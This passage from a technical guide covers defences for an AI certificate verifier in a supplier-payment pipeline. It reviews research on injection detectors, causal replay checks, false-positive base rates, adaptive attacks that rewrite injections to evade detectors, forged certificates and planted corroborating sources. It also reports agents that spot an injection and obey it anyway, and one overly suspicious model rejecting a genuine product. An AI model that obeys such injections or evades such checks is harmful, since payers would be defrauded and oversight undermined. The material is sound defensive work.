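The standard prompt may also have inflated the attack success rate. It instructs the verifier to return 1 if the submission "aligns with the question" and 0 if the submission states an answer that differs from the true one. A reworded question aligns with the original question and states no answer, so a model that returns 1 is arguably following the prompt correctly. This would help explain why o1 approved more attacks than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stricter prompt requiring the submission to state the true answer might have stopped many of these attacks with a single run, but the experiment tested only one standard prompt.

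The prompt for the false-answer run is even closer to the attack, because it explicitly tells the verifier to return 1 for a rephrased question. The detection results therefore show that capable models can recognise a rephrased question when the prompt describes one. A command to approve everything should also produce two approvals, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would.

### Honest answers and false references

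The false-answer run can cause a false alarm. The verifier has to treat "Penguin" as the true answer and reject a submission that may match what it learned in training. If it approves the honest submission, the check reports an attack.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *Judging Against the Reference*, although they were not studying attacks. They gave 13 models false reference answers for questions from four datasets and measured whether the models graded by the reference. In one condition, the models graded the originally correct answer against a false reference, as happens with an honest submission in the false-answer run. GPT-5 correctly rejected that answer in 91.8% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the dataset and on how the researchers chose the false reference. This implies false alarms on roughly 1% to 8% of honest answers.

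Other models did much worse. With randomly chosen false references on science questions, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected the originally correct answer only 23.1% of the time. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did so 96.2% of the time, so a larger model isn't necessarily a safer choice. The counterfactual experiment used prompts that emphasized the false answer more strongly, so these rates are only a rough guide.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' reliance on what they learned in training. The problem was smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker. It should be smaller still for a supplier's certificate, since the verifier has probably never seen its expiry date before.

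### Applying the method to a certificate

The harder problem for the manufacturer is that it doesn't know the true expiry date, so it has no true answer to replace. If it had a reliable record of the date, ordinary code could do the comparison. The closest test it can run is to have the verifier judge two claims, "valid until 2027" and "valid until 2093", against the same certificate. If the verifier approved both, something other than the printed date would be determining the verdict.

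This would expose an instruction to approve any claim, but it would probably miss the running example's instruction for automated reviewers to treat the certificate as valid until 2027. A verifier that followed that instruction would approve the 2027 claim and reject the 2093 claim, just as it would for a genuine certificate. Liu, Kondo and colleagues can exclude such cases because an attacker who knows the true answer could submit it. But the supplier knows what the manufacturer wants to see and has no honest certificate that shows it.

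The method also calls the verifier a second time, but only for requests the verifier approved the first time. If it approved 80% of requests, the average would be 1.8 calls per request. The extra call is probably a minor expense when the request is for a payment, and the missing reference answer is a more serious limitation.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection gives a model a separate task whose answer the checker already knows, puts the suspect text after it, and looks for that answer in the output. For example, the checker might tell the model to repeat a random seven-character string and ignore the text that follows. If the string is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. This method doesn't require a reference answer for the verifier's own task.

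Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, write the rule as follows:

flag x if k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

Here x is the suspect text, k is the secret string, s is the instruction to repeat it, and g is the model that carries out the test. The attacker may know how the test works but not which string the checker has chosen. A model that is easily distracted by embedded instructions is useful for this test because its vulnerability helps detect them.

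That is why DataSentinel trains g to be more vulnerable. In each round of training, a simulated attacker adjusts an injection so that g still repeats the string while the model under protection obeys the injection. The training then updates g to reduce this loss:

L(g) = −mean ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x꜀)) + β · mean ℓ(k, g(s ‖ xₜ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- ℓ is the cross-entropy between the secret string and the model's output, which is small when the model is likely to produce the string.
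- x꜀ is a text with an injection, and xₜ is a clean text.
- β is the weight given to clean texts, set to 1 in the main experiments.

The minus sign rewards g for failing to repeat the string when the text contains an injection, and the second term rewards it for repeating the string when the text is clean. Without the second term, a model that never repeated anything would get an excellent score and flag every document.

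#### Behaviour compared with opinion

Liu, Jia and colleagues used Mistral 7B to test several ways of detecting injections. They used 100 clean texts for each of seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. The table gives the range across the tasks.

| How they used Mistral 7B | Clean texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Asked directly whether the text contained injected instructions | 89–100% |
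| Known-answer detection, no extra training | 1–10% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% |

The same small model was nearly useless when asked for its opinion but quite informative when the researchers watched what it did. (The newer and larger models in the earlier comparison of text detectors are a better guide to what direct prompting can achieve.)

Untrained known-answer detection missed up to 21% of injections optimised by an automated attack, depending on what the injection asked for. DataSentinel missed at most 1% in the same comparison. Its training used only 500 summarisation tasks, so the training carried over to other kinds of work.

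Training it took about three hours and cost $0.90 in rented computing. Each test took 1.6 seconds on the researchers' hardware, while the protected model took 15.3 seconds to do its own task. A version with one billion parameters took 0.7 seconds per test and was almost as accurate.

#### Where the method fits a verifier poorly

DataSentinel works best when the injected task differs from the real one. When both tasks were sentiment analysis (labelling a text as positive or negative), it missed 87% of one type of adaptive attack. An attacker can then choose words that push the model towards the wrong label, without giving it a new task. A supplier can do much the same, because "supported" is already one of the verifier's permitted answers. Text that merely makes an expired certificate seem valid contains no instruction for the test model to follow, so the model still outputs the secret string.

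The method could also flag a clean certificate because it contains legitimate instructions. A certificate may tell its reader to consult an annex, and a test model trained to follow embedded instructions might do that and fail to return the string. The clean texts in the DataSentinel experiments were mostly short passages such as text messages and news sentences. The manufacturer would need to test the method on its own clean certificates before relying on the low false-positive rates from those experiments.

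When the check happens depends on where the known-answer task is placed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the task is in an agent's own prompt, the check can detect an injection only after the agent has acted on it. DataSentinel avoids this by running the check on a separate model before the protected one runs. The certificate verifier only returns a word, so either arrangement would be safe if the payment component waited for the check to finish.

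*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) later found that adaptive attacks can exploit a structural weakness in known-answer detection methods, including DataSentinel.

### Comparing runs to find the cause

Other checks change part of the request and see whether the model's action changes with it. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), the user's instruction is normally the main cause of an agent's next action, while outside text supplies evidence and details. In a successful injection, the outside text becomes the decisive cause. The paper argues for testing what caused the action because judgements of whether an action looks plausible are easy to manipulate.

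#### Removing the user's task

MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's task. The procedure at each step is:

1. Run the agent normally and record the tool calls it proposes, such as sending an email or retrieving a file.
2. Replace the user's task with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools, but keep all the text that earlier tools returned.
3. Run the agent on this masked version and add its proposed tool calls to a stored list.
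4. Compare the calls from the normal run with the stored list, and raise an alert if any two are similar enough.

If the agent proposes the same payment whether or not the user asked it to do anything, the request for that payment probably came from the outside text. The stored list is needed because the masked run can start on the injected task immediately, while the normal run may do part of the user's task first.

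Zhu and colleagues considered raising an alert whenever the masked run called any tool. They rejected this because many injections affect the masked run but fail to divert the normal one, and stopping the agent in those cases would interrupt useful work. The manufacturer might prefer the stricter rule, because a supplier whose injection failed has still tried to manipulate a payment, and a person should probably look at the file.

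They tested the method on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B using AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with injections. Combined with extra defensive prompting, the method reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o to 0.32%, while the agent still completed 68.72% of the users' tasks.

These results don't transfer easily to a verifier. An agent can call many tools with many possible details, so two matching calls are unlikely to be a coincidence, but a verifier with two permitted verdicts could easily return the same one twice by chance. And with the claim and criteria removed, the verifier has no question to answer, so a comparison might reveal very little.

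#### Removing the suspect text

*AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step with the user's request either kept or masked, and with the outside text either unchanged or sanitised, meaning that the system has tried to remove any instructions from it. The replays have no side effects, so a proposed payment doesn't go through. The system can repeat each replay several times to allow for random variation.

For the certificate verifier, the four replays might look like this. The outputs are hypothetical and assume that the verifier obeys the injection and that the sanitiser removes only the injection.

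| Claim and criteria | Certificate text | Expired certificate with an injection | Clean certificate valid until 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Original | Supported | Supported |
| Kept | Sanitised | Not supported | Supported |
| Masked | Original | May still describe the certificate as valid | No verdict |
| Masked | Sanitised | No verdict | No verdict |

The first two rows are the most useful. If sanitising the text reverses the verdict, the removed text must have affected the verdict. But if the sanitiser leaves the injection in place, the two verdicts agree and the check finds nothing. If it deletes a genuine renewal notice, the verdict on a clean certificate changes and the check raises a false alarm.

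Causal tests have a more basic problem when applied to verifiers. AttriGuard treats an action as suspicious when outside text causes it, but a verifier's verdict should depend on outside text. Deleting the expiry date from a valid certificate should change the verdict from "supported" to "not supported", and so should deleting an injection that got an expired certificate accepted. The test can identify the passage that decided the verdict, but a separate check must determine whether that passage was evidence or an instruction.

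Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they tested eight defences for agents on tasks that legitimately depend on outside text. Some defences looked effective on existing benchmarks because they suppressed that text, but they did poorly when the agent needed it. None of the eight combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Defences that act while the agent carries out its task could cost up to three times as much as running it undefended, and some refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

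For hidden text, the manufacturer doesn't have to choose what to remove. It can run the verifier once on the full text extracted from the PDF and once on only the words visible on the page. A change from "supported" to "not supported" would suggest that hidden text had affected the verdict, whatever that text said. This takes one extra call and no trained detector. Errors in reading the page image could also change the verdict, so a person should compare the two versions before the manufacturer accuses the supplier.

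## How often the checks are wrong

A security check can miss an injection, which lowers its true-positive rate, or flag a clean request, which raises its false-positive rate. BrowseSafe++, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests for both errors with 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean web pages. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a live website that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The other injections came from an earlier version of the benchmark.

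Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million suspicious pages. They asked three models, twice each, whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. The benchmark therefore leaves out injections that most of these models miss, so the true-positive rates below may overstate how well the checks detect subtle attacks.

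### Results on HTML pages

Chen and colleagues compared their own small trained detector with 16 other models on 9,175 pairs they had kept out of training. All the models worked from the same written policy. The table shows some of the results on HTML, the code used to write web pages, with true-positive rates calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
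|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector (0.8 billion parameters) | 98.29% | 1.35% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55% | 14.32% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on pages it answered | 90.44% | 6.53% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32% | 20.99% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50% | 4.03% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90% | 66.92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76% | 1.41% | 11% |

It is hard to tell from F1 alone whether a detector tends to miss attacks or flag clean pages. GPT-6 Astra has the best F1 of the models that Chen and colleagues didn't train, but it flags one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower F1 because it misses one attack in five, yet it raises less than a third as many false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 catches as many attacks as the trained detector but flags two-thirds of the clean pages. Its F1 of 73.90% is not far above the 66.7% that a program would score by flagging every page, since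 half of the test pages contain attacks.

The trained detector had an important advantage because Chen and colleagues tested it on the benchmark they had built to train it. The test pages were new to it, but they came from the same collection and rewriting process as the training pages. They may also contain near-copies of injections from the training pages, since most injections on the web follow a few dozen templates. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection is in a different language from the page, which could help a detector that had learned to notice the change. The other models were general models that had no training on these pages and used one fixed prompt.

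The benchmark also contains few attacks like the one on the certificate verifier. Chen and colleagues classify only 65 of the 38,675 injections as attempts to influence a ranking or review. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that a detector with an F1 of 98% would catch 98% of the instructions a supplier might write.

### The same page in another format

Chen and colleagues also converted each page to Markdown, which is plain text with a few formatting marks, and to an accessibility tree, the structured outline that a browser provides for screen readers. The trained detector did worse on both, although the injections were still there:

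| Format | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.29% | 1.35% |
| Markdown | 93.26% | 7.40% |
| Accessibility tree | 92.98% | 5.77% |

The companion detector for screenshots scored 93.32% with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate varied much less, from 13.82% to 15.10% across the three text formats. The text that the document reader extracts from a certificate is more like Markdown than HTML, so the manufacturer should probably expect a rate closer to 7.40% than to 1.35%.

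A stricter threshold lowers the trained detector's false-positive rate on Markdown to 0.88%, but it also lowers the true-positive rate from about 94% to 84%. On HTML, the stricter threshold lowers the true-positive rate by less than one percentage point.

The format also affected which attacks were caught. On Markdown, detection fell by only about 4 percentage points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for attempts to change the model's role or preferences. Checking several formats can catch some of these missed attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single format and 87.68% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection, though this rule also includes the false alarms from all three.

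### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also ran 15 of the models as browser agents that carried out a user's task on the attacked pages, while GPT-5.4 judged whether they had followed any part of the injection. The models did so in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had flagged the same page when asked to look for injections.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, and GPT-6 Astra on only 1.59%. The agents' instructions may have contributed to this, because they told each agent to finish every step without stopping for confirmation.

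These count as failures of the agent, because the detector gave the right answer. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that a model with a good detection score is a safe verifier. The failures are also a reason to run the security check as a separate call, even if it uses the verifier's own model, since that would have flagged about three-quarters of the pages on which these models went wrong.

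### Tests on unfamiliar data

Fomin used his activation probes to measure how much testing on familiar data inflates a detector's score. In the usual test, he trained the probe on some texts from every dataset and tested it on others. In the stricter test, he left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on that dataset.

He compared the two using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. The fall was larger for some kinds of text. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of business emails from Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, but 17.4% when it had trained on none, though the two figures come from different samples of the emails. The second case is the relevant one for a manufacturer whose certificates are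 new to the detector.

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier work better on new data. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to closing the gap.

#### The wording of the detector's prompt

The results of a prompted model depend on the prompt. Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B to judge 10,054 texts and changed only its instructions:

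| Prompt | Indirect injections caught | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last prompt flagged 91.1% of the clean emails from one dataset, which would make it useless for screening a supplier's correspondence, although it seems much the best if false alarms are ignored. Better prompts don't always raise more false alarms, since mentioning indirect injection more than doubled the detection rate and also reduced the false-positive rate.

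Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive. BrowseSafe++ contains a hint that they are still affected. Every clean page had to be judged benign in all its formats, apparently by Claude Sonnet 5, before it could enter the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 then flagged 25.32% of the clean HTML pages when given the standard detection prompt.

#### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

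In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 published detectors on the kind of text an agent receives from its tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (which imitates customer service for a shop and an airline). No language model took part in the replay, so the clean outputs were certain to contain no injections. The third benchmark, BIPIA, puts injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

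For the true-positive rates in the next table, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the clean texts in that benchmark. The last column uses each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
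| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |

PIGuard has the best score on BIPIA but misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, rankings on the two benchmarks were unrelated. Akinrele and Gowda likewise found that no detector was best on every test set. False-positive rates were more consistent. Detectors that often flagged clean outputs in AgentDojo tended to do so in τ-bench too, although their false-positive rates on ordinary prose predicted neither rate well.

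Trivial messages could also cause false alarms. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message saying only that the user's password had been updated.

Liu argues that detectors work on inputs of the same form as their training data. PIGuard's public training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other instructions, so training on an attack's wording gave it no advantage. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on injections inside documents and tool outputs, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack text in the training sources he searched.

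Liu also gave two general models the user's request and asked them whether the tool output was meant to make the assistant do something else. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught more than 60% of two kinds of attack that used code, but only 1% of BIPIA injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question. An instruction to return "supported" is like these BIPIA injections because it changes the answer. Liu asked mainly about unwanted actions, so the manufacturer's prompt would also need to cover attempts to change the verdict.

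#### Harmless text about security

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests whether detectors confuse the subject of a text with its purpose. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. Their best trained detector had an F1 of 98.8% on ordinary test data, where it flagged 1.2% of harmless texts. It flagged 31.4% of the prompts about these topics that came from public collections, and 48.1% of those Shire and Kim wrote to be difficult.

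A higher threshold wouldn't fix this, because the detector gave almost a third of these prompts a probability of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, each trained five times. None reached an F1 of at least 95% while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. Among the settings that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6%.

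Training on more harmless prompts of this kind nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim wrote, but a substantial share remained on prompts from public collections. The manufacturer could have the same problem if it trained the detector on clean certificates it had made up and then tested it on more made-up ones.

Simple keyword rules had this weakness too. They flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts about security but caught only 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test data.

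Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, and ordinary traffic should produce far fewer. However, subject matter also affected results for text unrelated to security. A simple word-frequency detector flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts and no harmless medical ones. Certificates contain much legal language, which is another reason to measure the false-positive rate on real certificates.

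### What a flag is worth

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Suppose the manufacturer receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 contain injections. At its HTML rates, the trained detector in BrowseSafe++ would catch about 98 of the injections and flag 1.35% of the 99,900 clean requests, or about 1,349. Only about 7% of its 1,447 flags would be correct.

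The general formula is

share of flags that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of requests that contain an injection, R is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. The table applies it to the same 100,000 requests.

| Detector | Injections caught | Clean requests flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, HTML, stricter threshold | 97 | 829 | 10.5% |
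| Trained detector, HTML | 98 | 1,349 | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | 80 | 4,026 | 1.9% |
| Trained detector, Markdown | 94 | 7,393 | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 97 | 14,306 | 0.7% |

GPT-6 Astra and the trained detector catch almost the same number of injections, but Astra raises about ten times as many flags. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the trained detector's flags would take about 120 hours to review and Astra's about 1,200.

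The rate of one injection in a thousand is a guess, though it's close to the resume study's upper estimate for resumes with explicit instructions. The share of flags that are real depends heavily on this rate. If 5% of requests contained an injection, 79% of the trained detector's flags would be real. At the rate of eight per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, there would be about 1,700 false alarms for every real injection. In the benchmark, where half of the pages are attacked, almost 99% of the flags are real.

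Page counts from Chen and colleagues give some evidence of this effect in practice. The classifier that protected their browser agent had flagged about 603,000 pages. Only 58,036 pages passed the six-vote test, and some of those came from a separate keyword search. So at most about one flagged page in ten contained an injection by that standard. The vote may have rejected some real injections, but probably too few to change the conclusion that most flagged pages had none.

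If one document in a thousand contains an injection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be real. Establishing a rate that low takes many clean documents. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 clean certificates without a false alarm.

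A flag that is probably false can still be useful. In the example, a flagged request is about 68 times as likely to contain an injection as an average one, and only about two injections remain among the 98,553 requests that the detector lets through. But a company that rejected every flagged certificate or accused its supplier of fraud would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

### Several checks in one run

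A pipeline may check the supplier's file, the extracted text, the claim, and everything that later components retrieve. If n checks are independent and each wrongly flags a share F of clean texts, the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

If each check has a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the formula gives a run with 15 checks about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). That chance is 18% at the trained detector's HTML rate of 1.35%, and 90% at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 14.32%. To keep false alarms below 1% of such runs, each check would need a false-positive rate below about 0.07%.

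Real checks aren't fully independent, because whatever confuses a detector once is likely to confuse it again. Liu's 97 AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs each, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs. The formula, which assumes independence, gives false alarms in roughly 70% of tasks. The measured figure was 59.8%, because the false alarms were somewhat concentrated in certain tasks. PIGuard would still have blocked more than half of the tasks with no attacker present.

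The same dependence limits how much repetition improves detection. Running one detector 15 times on a sentence it doesn't recognise will probably produce 15 misses.

### Attackers who revise their text

All of the detection rates so far come from tests with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who adapt to the defence. According to Fomin's summary, they bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and argued that tests with fixed attacks overstate how robust a defence is.

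Later researchers have mostly accepted this. Liu cites the result and describes his own detection rates as upper bounds for that reason. Fomin treats unfamiliar data and adaptive attackers as separate problems, so a detector that does well on new datasets may still fail against someone trying to get past it.

Chen and colleagues responded by building an adaptive attack into their benchmark. Their software tries an injection on an agent, examines why it failed and rewrites it, making up to 64 attempts. They ran it against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, the success rate averaged 78.79% across agents, with a low of 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 and a high of 95.41% for Kimi K2.

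That average measures how often the agents failed, and no detector was protecting them. To test a detector, Chen and colleagues put their trained one in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and repeated the attacks:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
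| Agent completed clean tasks | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, which is close to its result in the ordinary test. Given 64 attempts, the attacker found an injection that both passed the detector and worked on the agent in 82.81% of tasks. The detector also flagged 6.93% of the clean pages, which stopped some legitimate work.

With the detector in place, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded in 91.29% of tasks, compared with 66.67% for attacks that had to change something else, such as a file or a message. A verifier's verdict is an answer, so the higher figure is more relevant to the manufacturer.

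The supplier would be in a weaker position than the attacker in this experiment. After each failure, Chen and colleagues' software could examine a full record of what the agent did and try again at once. A supplier would usually learn only that the payment hadn't arrived, and would have to upload another certificate to find out more.

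## False statements that contain no instruction

A supplier doesn't need to get past a detector if the file contains no instruction to detect. Suppose the supplier with the expired certificate opens it in a PDF editor, changes the expiry year from 2025 to 2027 and uploads the result. The claim extractor copies the date accurately, the verifier finds that the certificate gives an expiry date in 2027, and the payment component releases the money. The checks have nothing to react to:

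| Check | Result for the forged certificate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the visible page with the extracted text | No difference | Both now contain 2027 |
| Validate the fields | Passes | 2027 is a permitted year |
| Pattern rules and detector | Nothing found | The wording is that of a genuine certificate |
| Known-answer detection | The test model returns the secret string | There is no instruction to distract it |
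| Ask about a second claim, "valid until 2093" | The verifier rejects it | It would do the same with a genuine certificate |

The verifier even meets the security requirement that submitted material may change the verdict only through its merits under the criteria, because the forged certificate satisfies these criteria as well as a real one would. The manufacturer asked whether the certificate gives a date in 2027, but it needed to know whether the certification body had issued a certificate with that date. The verifier cannot determine this from the verification request.

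### Attacks by content

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, names this kind of manipulation an "attack by content". The attacker supplies false, biased or incomplete information and lets the model draw the wrong conclusion from it. The paper compares two advertisements for a £100 airline ticket that a shopping agent might find. One also instructs the reader to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones, and a detector could flag that instruction. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The agent should probably buy the ticket if the promise is true, but will have wasted its user's money if it is false. The wording is the same either way, so no analysis of the wording can show whether the promise is true.

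OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar point about filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary. When an attack resembles an attempt to deceive a person, catching it means "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

False statements can also work better than instructions. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) added short texts to the news that a share-trading agent read about 15 US companies. False or misleading market information changed the agent's decision in 62% of attempts, compared with 14% for injected instructions. (The second figure rises to 16% without the quarter of instruction attempts that tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have.) The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, but the most direct kind of false report still succeeded 93% of the time with the larger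 GPT-4o, and GPT-5 resisted it no better.

The agent's developers told it to act on news, and the arrest of a company's chief executive is a good reason to sell, so acting on a false report of one didn't violate its instructions. However, its response depended heavily on how credible the report looked. Removing a credibility cue, such as a named source, cut one report's success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Genuine reports name their sources too, so a detector can't treat the cue as a warning sign. Wang and Saxena conclude that no check of content alone can tell a fabricated report from a genuine one of the same form. A defender needs to know where the report came from or compare it with the market data.

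### Fact-checking the certificate

Schlichtkrull argues that agents should borrow the methods of automated fact-checking, in which a program retrieves evidence about a claim and judges whether the claim is true. His proposal has five steps, which the manufacturer could apply like this:

1. Choose which claims to check. The expiry date decides a payment, so it justifies the cost of a search.
2. Retrieve other evidence. The verifier looks up the certificate number in the certification body's registry.
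3. Weigh each source. The supplier profits from a later date, and the registry's operator presumably doesn't.
4. Decide what to believe. The designer needs rules for a missing registry entry and for an entry that contradicts the certificate.
5. Explain the decision. If the registry gives 2025, the verifier reports both dates and why it preferred the registry's, so that an employee can review the conflict.

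The fourth step requires a change to the example pipeline, because its verifier can return only "supported" or "not supported". A certificate issued yesterday may not be in the registry yet. A third verdict, such as "not enough evidence", would let the manufacturer delay payment without treating the supplier as a forger.

Schlichtkrull tested whether models use such evidence. He gave 19 models 60 misleading documents on subjects such as finance, health and charity, and asked whether each document belonged in a summary for a user. He then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The averages below are calculated from his results for each model.

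| What the model received | Average share of attacks passed on | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% | 61.7–98.3% |
| The document and a refutation | 39% | 3.3–76.7% |
| The document and a source warning | 15% | 0–50.0% |
| All three | 5% | 0–31.7% |

The source warning helped more than the refutation for every model. That may depend on how strongly he worded each, but it suggests that a verifier should receive information about who wrote a document as well as a second opinion on its contents.

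The experiment shows how models use good evidence once they have it. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings himself, and all of them were correct, so it doesn't test whether models can find such evidence. By his account, the best fact-checking systems judge only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. He also reports results only for misleading documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often a mistaken warning would make a model discard an honest document. The manufacturer's task is easier than general fact-checking because it only requires looking up one number in one registry.

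### When the other sources are false too

Checking a claim against other sources fails if the attacker wrote those sources too. In experiments such as those in *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small share of planted false evidence reversed many of the verdicts of automated fact-checkers, and the defences tested helped only partly.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes planted sources convincing. The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions seeking product or service recommendations, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a chosen option. The table shows how often the models recommended that option.

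| Planted material | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to the agent | 0.3% |
| A hidden false claim, stated as fact | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Several apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An apparent authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

The success rate rose with the number of distinct sources but not when one source was repeated. The models evidently gave weight to agreement between sources without confirming that the sources were independent. These rates apply only when the attacker's pages are already in the search results, and getting them there is a large part of the work in practice.

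Attack success rates ranged from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. However, in a separate test of software recommendations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine product, the agent framework OpenClaw, in eight of ten cases with no attack present. A verifier this suspicious might protect the manufacturer from forgeries but also refuse to pay honest suppliers.

One defence looks for evidence that fits badly with the rest. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, built a filter that takes the 20 sentences retrieved for a claim and keeps the 10 least suspicious. Half of the suspicion score depends on each sentence's coherence with the others:

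coh(i) = (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over every other sentence j

Here k is the number of sentences, vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents sentence i, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. Half of a sentence's suspicion score depends on its coherence, with lower coherence giving a higher score. The other half depends on how far the sentence's vocabulary is from that of the largest group of similar sentences.

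The filter removed 70–86% of the planted sentences, but it always discards half of what it receives, so choosing at random would have removed about 50%. Qazi and colleagues planted the false sentences only in the evidence used to train the fact-checking model, so their results don't show how well the filter protects a system that retrieves false evidence while in use.

The method also assumes that most of the retrieved evidence is genuine. To check a certificate, the manufacturer may have only the supplier's own documents, such as a covering letter, a test report and a page on the supplier's website. If all of them give the date 2027, they will look coherent. Code in the pipeline should therefore count sources by who controls them, so that these three documents count as one.

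### A trusted reference

The manufacturer's best evidence is a registry that the supplier can't edit. A forged certificate could link to a fake registry, so the manufacturer should take the registry's address from its own records and never from the certificate.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* gives some evidence on the value of a genuine reference. Zscaler, which sells protection against malicious websites, ran the test in 2026 in its own isolated environment. It gave an agent running on each of 26 models the content of an actual fraudulent website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and asked which addresses were trusted for DeBank.

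| Other material the agent received | Models that rated the fake site legitimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Other web pages, but not the genuine site | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
| The genuine DeBank site | 0 of 26 |

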